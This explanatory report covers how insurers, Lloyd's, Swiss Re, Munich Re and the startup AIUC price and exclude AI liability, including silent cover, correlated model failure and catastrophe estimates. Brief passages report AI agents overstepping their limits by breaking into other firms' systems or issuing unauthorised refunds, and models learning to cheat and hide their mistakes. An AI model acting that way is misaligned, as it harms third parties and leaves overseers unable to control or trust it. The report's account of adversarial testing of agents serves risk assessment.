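# Insurers and reinsurers on AI liability and catastrophic AI risk

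## How do insurers end up paying for AI failures?

AI insurance covers losses that artificial intelligence systems cause. A handful of insurers sell it under that name, but much of the exposure is in ordinary business policies that don't mention AI. Insurers have only recently begun to work out how much of this exposure they hold and whether they want it.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm to someone else. Companies insure against it. In return for a premium, the insurer pays the damages, and usually the legal fees, up to a limit. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price. Insurers pass part of their losses on to reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers. Munich Re and Swiss Re are two of the biggest.

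Lloyd's of London is a marketplace, not an insurance company. Businesses called syndicates carry the risk. Each has its own capital and underwriters, and they compete for customers but often split large policies. A central body, also named Lloyd's, supervises them. It can order every syndicate to change its policy wording, and it makes them all run the same disaster scenarios to test each syndicate and the market as a whole, as Lloyd's explained in *Cyber Underwriting* (2022), a presentation to a US Treasury advisory committee.

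### One chatbot and three policies

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and treated the chatbot as part of the website.

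The damages came to C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, which is too little for an airline to claim on its insurance. If the chatbot had given 10,000 passengers the same answer, the damages would be about C$6.5 million, and the airline would check whether its policies covered them.

Professional liability insurance, also known as errors and omissions (E&O), looks like the best fit because it pays when a mistake in a firm's services costs a customer money. But it is debatable whether a refund rule on a website is a "professional service." The identity of the provider could also be disputed, because many of these policies may cover only services by natural persons, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures*.

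Cyber insurance mainly covers break-ins, data breaches and online fraud, and there was no break-in here. Law360's *Insurance Coverage For ChatGPT Legal Fiasco* (2023) describes a similar problem, in which a hypothetical lawyer faces a malpractice suit over things a chatbot made up. The E&O insurer could point to a cyber exclusion. The cyber insurer could reply that there was no attack or software error, since making things up may be within the chatbot's design. Each could also argue that the other should pay first.

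That leaves commercial general liability, the policy most businesses think of as their basic protection. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Moffatt lost only money, so this policy would probably not have paid, whether or not AI was involved. It would matter much more if a chatbot defamed someone or gave advice that put a customer in hospital. Even then, Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, told IAPP for *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that the industry is still working out whether an injury from an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber insurance.

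An interviewee in Insurance Business' *Specialized AI insurance needed as adoption accelerates* said that no insurance product covered Air Canada's liability. That seems too strong, because an errors and omissions (E&O) claim might have succeeded, and no court has ruled on one.

When a policy neither names nor excludes AI losses, the insurer may have to pay for a risk it never priced. Insurers and their lawyers call this silent AI cover. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out that the uncertainty also hurts customers, who may count on cover that the insurer later disputes, or never file a claim that the insurer would have had to pay. Which policy applies depends largely on how the injured party's lawyers frame the case. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* gives the example of a single AI system that leads to a software-defect claim under one policy and a discrimination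 claim under another.

Nobody has a good measure of how much silent cover exists. The startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells explicit AI cover, estimates that silent cover makes up over 90% of the exposure from AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Policy wordings written for 'pre-AI world'* reported a survey by the broker Gallagher, which found that one in five insurance professionals had seen a client suffer an AI-related loss or claim in the past year. Insurance fully covered just over half of the claims.

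### The precedent of silent cyber

Insurers have already faced this problem with hacking. In 2017 the Russian government released NotPetya, malware that destroyed data at hundreds of organisations in dozens of countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in losses, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (2019) estimated the insured losses at more than $3 billion. About 85% of that fell on property policies that did not expressly cover cyber attacks. Although NotPetya taught insurers to fear a single cause hitting many policies, two very large claims made up over 80% of the insured total.

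Some insurers refused to pay, invoking their exclusions for acts of war. The drug company Merck fought eight of them. A New Jersey appeals court held in 2023 that the war exclusion did not apply, and Merck reportedly settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

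By then the market had changed its contracts. In July 2019 Lloyd's (2019) ordered its underwriters to either affirm or exclude cyber cover in every policy, beginning with property policies from January 2020. Where local law prevented them from changing the wording, underwriters had to assume in their risk calculations that they were covering cyber. The last phase ended in July 2021, and Lloyd's later reported that 97.2% of policies had a clarifying clause.

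Clear wording does not guarantee wide cover, however. In August 2022 Lloyd's also told syndicates to exclude state-backed attacks from their standalone cyber policies once the damage reaches a catastrophic threshold, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. A customer with a cyber policy now knows much better what its policy covers, but it may have to bear the worst losses itself.

### Affirm or exclude

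Insurers have been making the same choice about AI since 2025. They are moving faster this time, and so far no order like the one from Lloyd's has pushed them all to act at once.

Some insurers write AI explicitly into their policies, which is called affirmative cover. It includes a few specialist AI policies as well as changes to ordinary ones. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* reports that the insurer CFC is adding explicit AI language to seven of its core lines, including professional liability and cyber, but still describes the affirmative market as "early and thin". Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are moving towards affirmative cover while American insurers concentrate on exclusions.

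The best-known exclusions come from Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the standard forms that most American general liability policies are based on. In January 2026 it released three optional clauses. Form CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to separate policies for products and completed work, and excludes bodily injury and property damage. The definition of generative AI, reprinted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can create "content or responses". It lists examples from text to code but isn't limited to them.

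W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, went much further in 2025 with what the trade calls an "absolute" exclusion. Berkley wrote it for E&O policies, for directors and officers (D&O) policies, which pay when someone sues a company's managers, and for fiduciary policies, which protect the people who run benefit plans. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. That includes claims that an employee failed to spot another party's deepfake, that a company had no internal policy on AI, or that it misdescribed its AI to shareholders. Lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth, writing for policyholders in the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, object that the definition of AI is too vague for the people who buy policies and judge claims. Their objection has merit, because the definition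 covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, which includes spam filters.

In Air Canada's case, Verisk's forms would have changed nothing, because general liability insurance did not cover Moffatt's kind of loss. Berkley's clause would have removed coverage under errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, the one policy with a decent chance of paying, because the clause expressly lists promises by "a chatbot or virtual customer service agent".

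It is unclear how many insurers use the exclusions, and the high estimates are doubtful. A co-founder of Testudo, a startup that sells cover for the resulting gap, predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's forms immediately. InsuranceNewsNet's *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* cites unnamed industry estimates that a large majority of new commercial forms already carry the language. It also reports that regulators have approved AI exclusions for Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, though approval does not show that the insurers use them. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, said in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Lam defends exclusions on the grounds that without them an underwriter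 might refuse the customer altogether. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, expects rapid adoption but says a policy that excludes AI is hard to sell to a business that uses AI everywhere.

### A map of 55 threats

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to establish which AI risks the market now covers. It compares 55 AI threats, largely from published security catalogues, with 26 insurance items: 14 products with affirmative AI cover, six older kinds of policy and six exclusion regimes. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, using language models to help find sources, and settled disagreements by discussion. They found no public position for 969 combinations. Of the other 461, they coded 52.7% as affirmatively covered, 27.5% as silent and 19.7% as excluded.

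They then sorted the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Where the risk sits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Affirmatively insured | False output ("hallucination"), copyright infringement, a model's accuracy decaying over time | Several products publicly name the threat |
| 2. Silent | Staff using AI tools without permission, attacks that run up a victim's computing bill | Older policies may pay, depending on wording |
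| 3. Actively excluded | AI-generated drawings and specifications in the work of design professionals | Often insurable elsewhere, but these insurers decline |
| 4. Outside conventional private insurance | False claims about a company's own AI, failure of one model that thousands of firms rely on | Ordinary insurance does not fit |

Leung and colleagues call the 52.7% an upper bound because they coded what insurers claim in public, not what their contracts contain, and counted a product page that mentions "hallucination" as cover. They also counted combinations, not money, so a new product with few customers weighs as much as the standard cyber policy. General liability is not among the six older policies they coded. It appears in the map only through the clauses that exclude AI from it, so the map omits any silent cover it still provides.

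A companion study matched the same threats to 3,054 AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found no incidents of declining model accuracy, which seven products affirmatively cover, while only three affirmatively cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Insurers do not seem to have designed their cover around what goes wrong most often, though incident reports are a poor guide to insured losses because a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news.

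### Why a shared flaw is hard to insure

Leung and colleagues regard the failure of a widely used model as the only new problem for insurance in the fourth tier. Lying about one's products was never insurable. Model failure is a new problem because thousands of unrelated businesses now run on models from a few developers, and a fault in one model reaches all of them at once. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes the same problem inside a single factory, where one badly calibrated vision system passes a whole defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

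A simple calculation shows why this worries underwriters more than the size of any single claim. If an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, its expected annual loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation, which measures how much losses vary around that average, is $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about $3.1 million. Losses would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. An insurer that collects $13 million in premiums and keeps another $10 million in reserve can therefore sell these policies with little risk of being unable to pay claims.

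Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only danger is a hidden flaw with a 1% chance of surfacing in any year. The expected loss is still $10 million, but the standard deviation is just under $100 million. In 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $1 billion. Each customer's risk is the same as before, but the premium that was comfortable then is now far too low.

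Selling more policies does not help either. If failures are independent, growing from 1,000 policies to 100,000 cuts the standard deviation from 31% of the expected loss to about 3%, which is why insurance works. With a shared flaw, that percentage does not fall at all, and the bad year costs $100 billion. Experience also gives the insurer little warning, because the chance of ten years without a claim is about 90%, and throughout those years the business looks like pure profit.

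Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Customers use different models for different purposes and catch errors at different speeds. If the correlation between any two policies is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 999ρ, so a correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, to about $10.4 million. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI, and none of the affirmative products that Leung and colleagues examined has a published claims history from which to estimate it.

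An insurer can protect itself by capping what it pays on each policy, or by buying reinsurance. The reinsurer has the same problem on a larger scale. If it covers ten insurers whose customers all depend on one model, all ten will send it claims at the same time when that model fails.

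## How serious do Lloyd's, Swiss Re and Munich Re think the risk is?

All three expect AI to bring more claims and worry that many could arrive at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. But none seems to have published an estimate of what an AI catastrophe would cost. The biggest figures come from AIUC and from brokers, who earn money when companies buy AI cover. Most of what the three institutions have said comes from economists and specialist underwriters, and very little from their chief executives.

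### Lloyd's

Rachel Turk, Chief of Performance & Strategy at Lloyd's, said in the quarterly briefing to the market on 14 May 2026 that AI complicates cyber insurance because attackers use it and because it raises new questions about what policies cover (Wells, 2026, *Lloyd's warns AI is amplifying evolving cyber risk vectors*). She added that it is not always clear whether underwriters intend their cyber policies to include or exclude liability.

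AI was probably a side issue in the briefing. Lloyd's short published summary, *Q2 Market Message 2026* (2026), lists market conditions, capital and the Middle East, but not AI. Turk seemed more worried about price. Lloyd's rated the adequacy of cyber premiums as "Marginal" and their direction as "Rapid Weakening". She said that, even leaving AI aside, the cyber market has no history of catastrophe losses to check its assumptions against.

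Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber by ordering underwriters to change their wording. This time Turk wants underwriters to make the changes themselves. She acknowledged that Lloyd's has a mixed record of dictating wording, and Insurance Times quotes her as saying that Lloyd's will "lean heavily" on the Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), the trade body for the firms that run the syndicates.

This is unlikely to work while prices are falling, because an underwriter who adds an AI exclusion may lose the customer to a competitor who leaves the wording vague. An order to the whole market would remove that problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AIUC, calls on regulators and the Council of Lloyd's to encourage or order insurers to end silent AI cover by a fixed date.

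Turk also said Lloyd's was updating its cyber disaster scenarios. There is no sign yet of a separate scenario for AI. In July 2026, Trout and colleagues were still urging the Council of Lloyd's to commission one and to track AI exposure across the market.

Patrick Tiernan, the Chief Executive, has been less specific than Turk. Tiernan (2026), in *Chief Executive's statement on the Half Year Results 2026*, named cyber warfare and "the weaponisation of AI" among the threats to digital infrastructure. The statement does not mention liability for AI that fails by accident, or an AI catastrophe. Tiernan said governments have an essential role where extreme risks, such as terrorism and flood, exceed what commercial insurers can reasonably carry. He also warned that governments may not be able to afford the next rescue. Both points would apply to a very large AI loss, though Tiernan did not say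 so.

The Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) is the best evidence of what ordinary underwriters think. The association collected 144 responses in mid-2025, 94% of them from underwriters, and published the results on 22 January 2026. It asked about one loss scenario in each of four lines of business. Respondents rated the potential impact highest in professional indemnity, the British name for professional liability insurance, where an AI tool contributes to bad advice and a client loses money. Cyber underwriters found it plausible that an AI malfunction could take down a computer system, but they trusted their customers to limit the damage. Respondents also found a crash involving a self-driving vehicle plausible, but they disagreed about how much it would cost. They considered a product recall highly unlikely because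 few manufacturers were using AI in design or production.

David Powell, the association's Head of Technical Underwriting, described the level of concern as "moderate overall" and expected exposures to grow. His assessment was reasonable in mid-2025, but business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% that year, according to Trout and colleagues, so the answers describe a smaller exposure than insurers have now. The published findings also treat each line of insurance separately and don't show what underwriters think would happen if one faulty model caused losses in all four.

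Nearly half of the respondents thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. Trout and colleagues see a worrying disconnect between this and a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because a company can manage a chatbot adequately without such a system. Underwriters may also have picked the more careful customers. Trout and colleagues accept this but doubt that it explains the whole difference.

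### Swiss Re and Munich Re

Swiss Re's main statement on the subject is *AI adoption is reshaping the risk landscape* (2026), which its research arm, Swiss Re Institute, published in January of that year. It lists new exposures that do not fit neatly into existing types of insurance, including liability for faulty or biased algorithms, intellectual property disputes, fraud, and business interruption without physical damage. Reliance on a few cloud and AI providers adds accumulation risk. Insurance News' *AI boom brings emerging risks for insurers* notes another risk from the full report, that AI may make it easier to abuse the legal system in liability cases. This would raise the cost of claims unrelated to any AI failure.

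Swiss Re's economists expect premiums to rise in the near term because new data centres need insurance. After that, they expect AI to shift demand between types of insurance more than increase it (Gallin, 2026, *AI-driven disruption to reallocate rather than increase insurance demand*). For example, an accounting firm that replaced half its staff with software would need less insurance against injuries at work and perhaps more against bad advice. An insurer that sells mostly workplace injury cover would lose business.

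Swiss Re also publishes SONAR, a report on emerging risks that draws on suggestions from its underwriters and other staff. The latest edition as of mid-2026, *SONAR 2025* (2025), rates digital technology as a high-impact structural risk and calls it "mostly a liability insurance story". It gives deepfakes and disinformation the same high rating, because they help people defraud insurers, and has a separate entry on AI and electronic records in health services. Its headline risks do not include a catastrophic AI failure. This is weak evidence that Swiss Re is unconcerned, since the company cautions that SONAR does not cover its entire view of emerging risks.

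Munich Re has sold AI insurance since 2018, longer than almost anyone, and its specialists discuss the subject in more detail. Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* reports that Michael Berger, Munich Re's head of AI insurance, described the accumulation problem at a Canadian industry conference. He is concerned about foundation models, the large general models that other companies build their products on. He compared the shared errors they could cause to the accumulation that insurers already face from natural catastrophes and cyber attacks.

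He also said that some standard actuarial assumptions fail for AI errors, including the law of large numbers, on which ordinary insurance relies. Munich Re therefore hires mathematicians and estimates error rates from developers' tests of their models, without waiting for claims. This could work well for a single model's error rate, but it helps much less with accumulation, because testing one model gives no information about how many policyholders depend on it or whether their losses would coincide.

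Munich Re's researchers have also studied that second problem. A summary published alongside the company's *Generating content with AI* describes a 2025 project that used simulations and real data to examine several models working together. When the models' errors were correlated, small individual risks added up to significant failures of the whole system. Another paper, on liability in the United States, predicts long, expensive lawsuits and finds that some AI risks are entirely uninsured.

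Munich Re expects AI to "test the limits of traditional insurance" and tells prospective customers that its AI cover, aiSure, suits events that happen often and cost little each time. Catastrophes are rare and expensive, so Munich Re's confidence that AI is insurable applies to everyday errors and doesn't indicate its view of catastrophic risk.

Neither Swiss Re's chief executive, Andreas Berger, nor Munich Re's, Christoph Jurecka, appears to have said anything in public about catastrophic AI losses. Berger took over in 2024 and Jurecka in January 2026.

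### A $100 billion disaster

AIUC's July 2026 study has the largest numbers. Its 37 listed authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Stanford and Oxford. Only the lead author, Cristian Trout of AIUC, is responsible for the whole text. The others contributed to or reviewed particular sections, may disagree with the rest, and do not speak for their employers.

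AIUC's estimate that over 90% of the exposure is silent comes from this study, but Trout and colleagues took the figure from a 2026 Aon fact sheet and show no working for it. In the same passage, they quote the view that portfolio managers at insurers "don't know how exposed they are to AI risks", because they have no data. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could know what share of the exposure is silent. The general idea is plausible, since explicit AI policies are new and pay at most about $50 million each, while far more businesses hold ordinary policies. But it would be safer to read the 90% as meaning that nearly all the exposure is silent than as a measurement.

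Their worst case is a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage that costs the United States several trillion dollars in lost output over five years. For comparison, Lloyd's expects to collect about £64 billion in premiums for every kind of risk in 2026. The extra damage would come from the reaction, as insurers rushed to exclude AI from their policies, companies without insurance stopped using it, regulators clamped down, and investors sold.

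These figures are not based on a modelled event. Trout and colleagues argue that an AI catastrophe might resemble a cyber catastrophe, and they cite two scenarios from the University of Cambridge. One, from 2014, concerned a "logic bomb", malicious code that lies hidden until something triggers it. The other, written with Lloyd's in 2015, concerned an attack on the American power grid. They also call for AI scenarios with defined events and probable maximum losses, which implies that nobody has built any yet.

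They also cite the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2026 dollars, they put the loss of life at $14 billion, the property loss at $42 billion, and the total cost, including lost output, at about $150 billion. The total was about 2.7 times the direct loss. If $100 billion in damage led to $3 trillion in lost output, the multiple would be 30. The attacks are poor evidence for a multiple near 30, though they are good evidence that a sudden withdrawal of insurance makes a disaster worse, as it did when airlines and builders could no longer get terrorism cover.

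The authors reply that federal intervention after 2001 kept the total down, and that the American economy now depends heavily on AI. They cite estimates that AI investment supplied over one percentage point of economic growth in 2025, and that the top AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. A loss of confidence in AI could therefore be very expensive. But disappointing profits could cause the same kind of crash without any accident, and most of the damage would fall on shareholders and workers, whom liability insurance does not protect.

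Trout and colleagues expect the private market to handle losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty software update crashed computers around the world, cost the United States tens of billions. They expect almost no private cover for losses above $50 billion. That threshold is a judgement too, but whether the true figure is $40 billion or $80 billion matters less, because the scenarios that worry them most, such as a pandemic started with AI's help, would cost far more than either.

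Kevin Kalinich of Aon, one of the 37 authors, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent got prices or diagnoses wrong, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. At an average of $1 million each, 10,000 losses would total $10 billion, at least 20 times the single loss he considers manageable. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports the same worry about correlated losses at another reinsurance broker.

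Three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supply over 80% of the models that businesses build on, which raises the risk of such a failure. Trout and colleagues point to three things that lower it: each company offers several families of models, which fail in different ways; most application developers keep a backup from another provider; and developers patch flaws quickly. Backups protect well against an outage but do little when a model keeps running and returns believable wrong answers, because the customer doesn't know to switch. Correlated losses could also start outside the models, since a single court ruling that widened liability for AI would raise the expected claims on thousands of policies at once.

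### Few confirmed losses so far

AIUC stands to profit if the study alarms companies, because those companies are potential customers for its insurance and for the standard it publishes for AI agents. The study discloses a conflict of interest, but only in a footnote to its comparison of standards, not beside the loss estimates.

AIUC estimates that good AI insurance is worth about $200 billion to the American economy over ten years. It started from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will add 5.4% to output. It then lowered the country's AI readiness score from 0.77 to 0.71 in a bad scenario, raised it to 0.79 in a good one, and scaled the forecast to match. The two scenarios differ by $205 billion. That difference comes entirely from the scores AIUC chose, and the company offers no evidence that insurance would change the score by that much.

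Some of the study's evidence is reassuring. AIUC's analysis of public data found that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The study warns that the data are noisy, and says that the worst incidents seem to be getting worse even as the rate falls. It contrasts Air Canada's refund with a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which says that false statements by Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

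Allianz, which also sells insurance but has its own claims to examine, gave a calmer account in July 2026. Its *AI Risk* reports that confirmed AI losses remain limited, and that on claims data alone AI would not rank among the most significant causes of loss. The clearest exception is in directors and officers insurance, where companies that exaggerated their use of AI already face claims. In Allianz's annual survey of business risks, however, AI had risen from tenth place to second in a year, the largest rise of any risk.

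Michael Daum, who heads the Allianz team for AI claims, warned against taking too much comfort from this. He thinks AI probably played a part in many cyber attacks and business failures where nobody can prove it. If he is right, the claims data are too low, but the data cannot confirm this or show by how much.

Public records are broadly consistent with Allianz's view. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which found that businesses that merely use AI barely appear in the data yet. Those businesses are the main customers for the policies in dispute. But lawsuits are increasing. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related suits by American consumers in 2025, up 140% in a year. Liability claims also often take years to reach an insurer.

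The low number of AI claims so far is good evidence that everyday losses have been small, but it is very little evidence about the catastrophe Kalinich describes, because a rare shared flaw would most likely not have caused any claims yet.

Insurers have begun to change their policy wording in response to misbehaving AI agents. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reported in August that cyber insurers, who had spent years defining a hack, now had to work out what to do about agents. If a company's agent gets into another firm's computers while trying to finish an ordinary task, the victim has suffered an intrusion, but there is no criminal, and the company that ran the agent never meant to break in. Each firm's insurer would then have grounds to dispute coverage.

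In September OpenAI disclosed that its models had learned to cheat and hide their mistakes. Insurance Business' *OpenAI admits its AI models have learned to cheat* (2026) linked this to the question of who pays when an AI system misbehaves. Lloyd's, Swiss Re and Munich Re do not seem to have announced any changes in response to OpenAI's incidents.

### What the AI developers could pay

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general models, hold little insurance for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks with Aon's help, though one of its sources said the amount was much lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors over pirated books cost $1.5 billion, five times the $300 million figure. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI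 Training* (The Rio Times, 2026).

The comparison is only a guide to scale, because it sets one company's insurance against another company's settlement, and many liability policies would not cover deliberate copying. The settlement did not endanger Anthropic. Yahoo Finance reported in June 2026 that the company's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, so $1.5 billion was less than two weeks of revenue. A $100 billion loss would be more than two years of revenue, before any expenses.

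## What do Munich Re's aiSure and the startup AIUC insure?

The AI policies on sale today are meant for much smaller losses than that. Munich Re's aiSure mainly pays when a model makes more mistakes than its seller promised or its user planned for. AIUC arranges liability insurance for companies whose AI agents have gone through its tests.

### How aiSure works

Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. If a bank doubts that such a model is as accurate as advertised, the software company selling it can guarantee its accuracy and buy insurance against having to pay out on the guarantee.

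The company and the insurer first choose a measure of performance. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the specialist insurer Mosaic, gave some examples in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*: a property valuation might have to fall within 10% of the final sale price, or a fraud detector might have to catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Both can be checked later, when the house sells or the cardholder complains. A model that writes marketing copy would be much harder to insure this way.

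Next, Munich Re examines how the company built the model and how well it has worked, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data and poor monitoring after launch. *Insuring AI*, Prosiegel's 2023 presentation to actuaries, also includes stress tests and checks on how much the results vary over time and between subsets of the data. Munich Re uses these records to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. A more accurate and stable model gets a lower premium. The policy sets a performance threshold, and if the model does worse, the insurer pays for the excess errors.

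Suppose a vendor guarantees that its fraud model will err on at most 2% of 100,000 transactions, but it errs on 2.6%. That makes 2,600 errors, 600 more than the guarantee allows. At $200 for each excess error, the loss is $120,000 before any deductible (the part of a loss that the customer bears). The insurance doesn't cover the other 2,000 errors, which cost $400,000 at the same rate.

Bad luck alone would almost never trigger this policy. If the true error rate is 1.8% and errors are independent, the expected number of errors is 1,800 with a standard deviation of about 42, so the threshold is nearly five standard deviations above that. The insurer is therefore pricing the chance that the true rate is, or will become, higher than 1.8%. If it estimates a 10% chance that the rate will rise to 2.6%, its expected payout is about $12,000. It would charge more than that to cover its expenses and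 the possibility that 10% is too low.

More test data gives a more precise estimate of a model's error rate. An error rate of 1.8% measured on 5,000 transactions is compatible with a true rate of about 1.4% to 2.2%, so the model might already be over the threshold. With 100,000 transactions, the range is 1.7% to 1.9%. This is presumably why Mosaic insists on historical data that compare a model's predictions with what happened.

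### When the data or the model changes

Even a very large test can mislead if the future differs from the past. Prosiegel distinguishes two ways this can happen. The first is covariate shift, in which the model receives a different mix of inputs. Suppose the fraud model errs on 1% of domestic payments and 5% of foreign ones, and a fifth of payments are foreign. The overall error rate is 1.8%. If the bank expands abroad and the foreign share doubles to two-fifths, the rate rises to 2.6%, although the model is no worse at either kind of payment. An underwriter who has the results for each subset can calculate the new rate in advance.

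In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. For example, criminals learn which payments the model lets through and start making theirs look similar. The error rate then rises within each group, and old data are little help in estimating by how much.

General-purpose models make pricing even harder. Munich Re says it can insure any type of model, including generative AI, but a model that answers questions on any subject has no single error rate, so the parties have to pick a narrow task and agree on what counts as a wrong answer. The supplier may also replace the model with a new version, and the performance records would then describe the old one.

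Errors are also not independent in practice. Munich Re points out on its *aiSure* web page that a model will keep making the same mistake until someone finds and corrects it, so the standard deviation of 42 is far too small for many real systems.

### Cover for sellers and cover for users

Most of the customers Munich Re names are vendors. Barkr, for example, values luxury goods that people use as collateral for loans. It promises to pay lenders the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re insures that promise. LiveEO uses satellite images to help companies comply with the EU's deforestation rules, and Munich Re covers eligible losses from incorrect classifications.

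A company that uses AI in its operations can insure its own losses instead. Munich Re gives the example of a carmaker that relies on AI for the final inspection of its cars. If the AI's error rate rises above the agreed level and the carmaker ships substandard cars, the policy covers the financial loss. Neither the carmaker nor Barkr has to show that anyone was negligent.

Another version of aiSure covers lawsuits, including claims of discrimination or copyright infringement. An airline in Air Canada's position would need this version, unless the vendor had guaranteed the chatbot's answers.

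Michael von Gablenz heads the team, called Insure AI, from Palo Alto, and Susana Latorre Bojanini leads its business in Europe and the Middle East. aiSure is meant for frequent, small losses, but Munich Re notes that many small errors can add up to a large loss or lead to a class action. Munich Re does not appear to have published a standard limit, a list of exclusions or claims figures.

### The Mosaic partnership

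In February 2026, Mosaic launched a policy with Munich Re that pays AI developers and vendors up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic sells and underwrites the policy, while Munich Re contributes its methods and data analysis. Von Gablenz said the deal brings aiSure's expertise to "the reinsurance side", so Munich Re probably takes a share of the losses as Mosaic's reinsurer.

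The policy has a performance trigger, so it pays when a measured result misses an agreed threshold, with no need to prove negligence. Mixides calls this "parametric-like". A fully parametric policy pays a fixed sum when, for example, wind speed passes a certain level, whatever the damage. Mosaic's policy instead reimburses what the vendor owes its customer under the guarantee, so the loss still has to be calculated. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment remain under the vendor's cyber and E&O policies.

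Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this kind of cover already has claims experience behind it, but gave no number or amount.

### AIUC and its standard

Rune Kvist, Brandon Wang and Rajiv Dattani founded AIUC in 2024, according to Emergence's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page by one of its investors. Kvist, the chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product hire. Wang had founded a consumer underwriting business. Dattani was a McKinsey partner and later chief operating officer of METR, which tests frontier models. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, according to Goldman (2025), *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. By September 2026 AIUC had raised $40 million, according to Neely (2026), *AIUC $40m*, a post by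 a technology consultant.

Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Some are technical, such as a filter that checks an agent's answers against source documents, and others are organisational, such as a plan for responding to incidents.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, shows how the controls work for an agent that might pay a refund without permission. The company must restrict which tools the agent can use, cap the number or value of its transactions, and log what it does. The company can also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority.

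Outside auditors check the controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews all the material and issues a one-year certificate, with new tests every quarter. Kvist and Dattani described the process in November 2025 on The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host, Nathan Labenz, has invested in AIUC. Customers pay five or six figures a year. The testers work from a database of real incidents, including Air Canada's refund, and from research on how to break models. In the first round, up to 25% of some kinds of attack succeed. After the customer adds safeguards, that rate often falls by 90%.

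A certificate does not mean that an agent has met a fixed error rate. Kvist said that much of the standard is about disclosure, so that a hospital and a retailer can read the same report and reach different decisions. This is sensible for buyers, but an insurer setting a price can learn little from the certificate alone and more from the test results.

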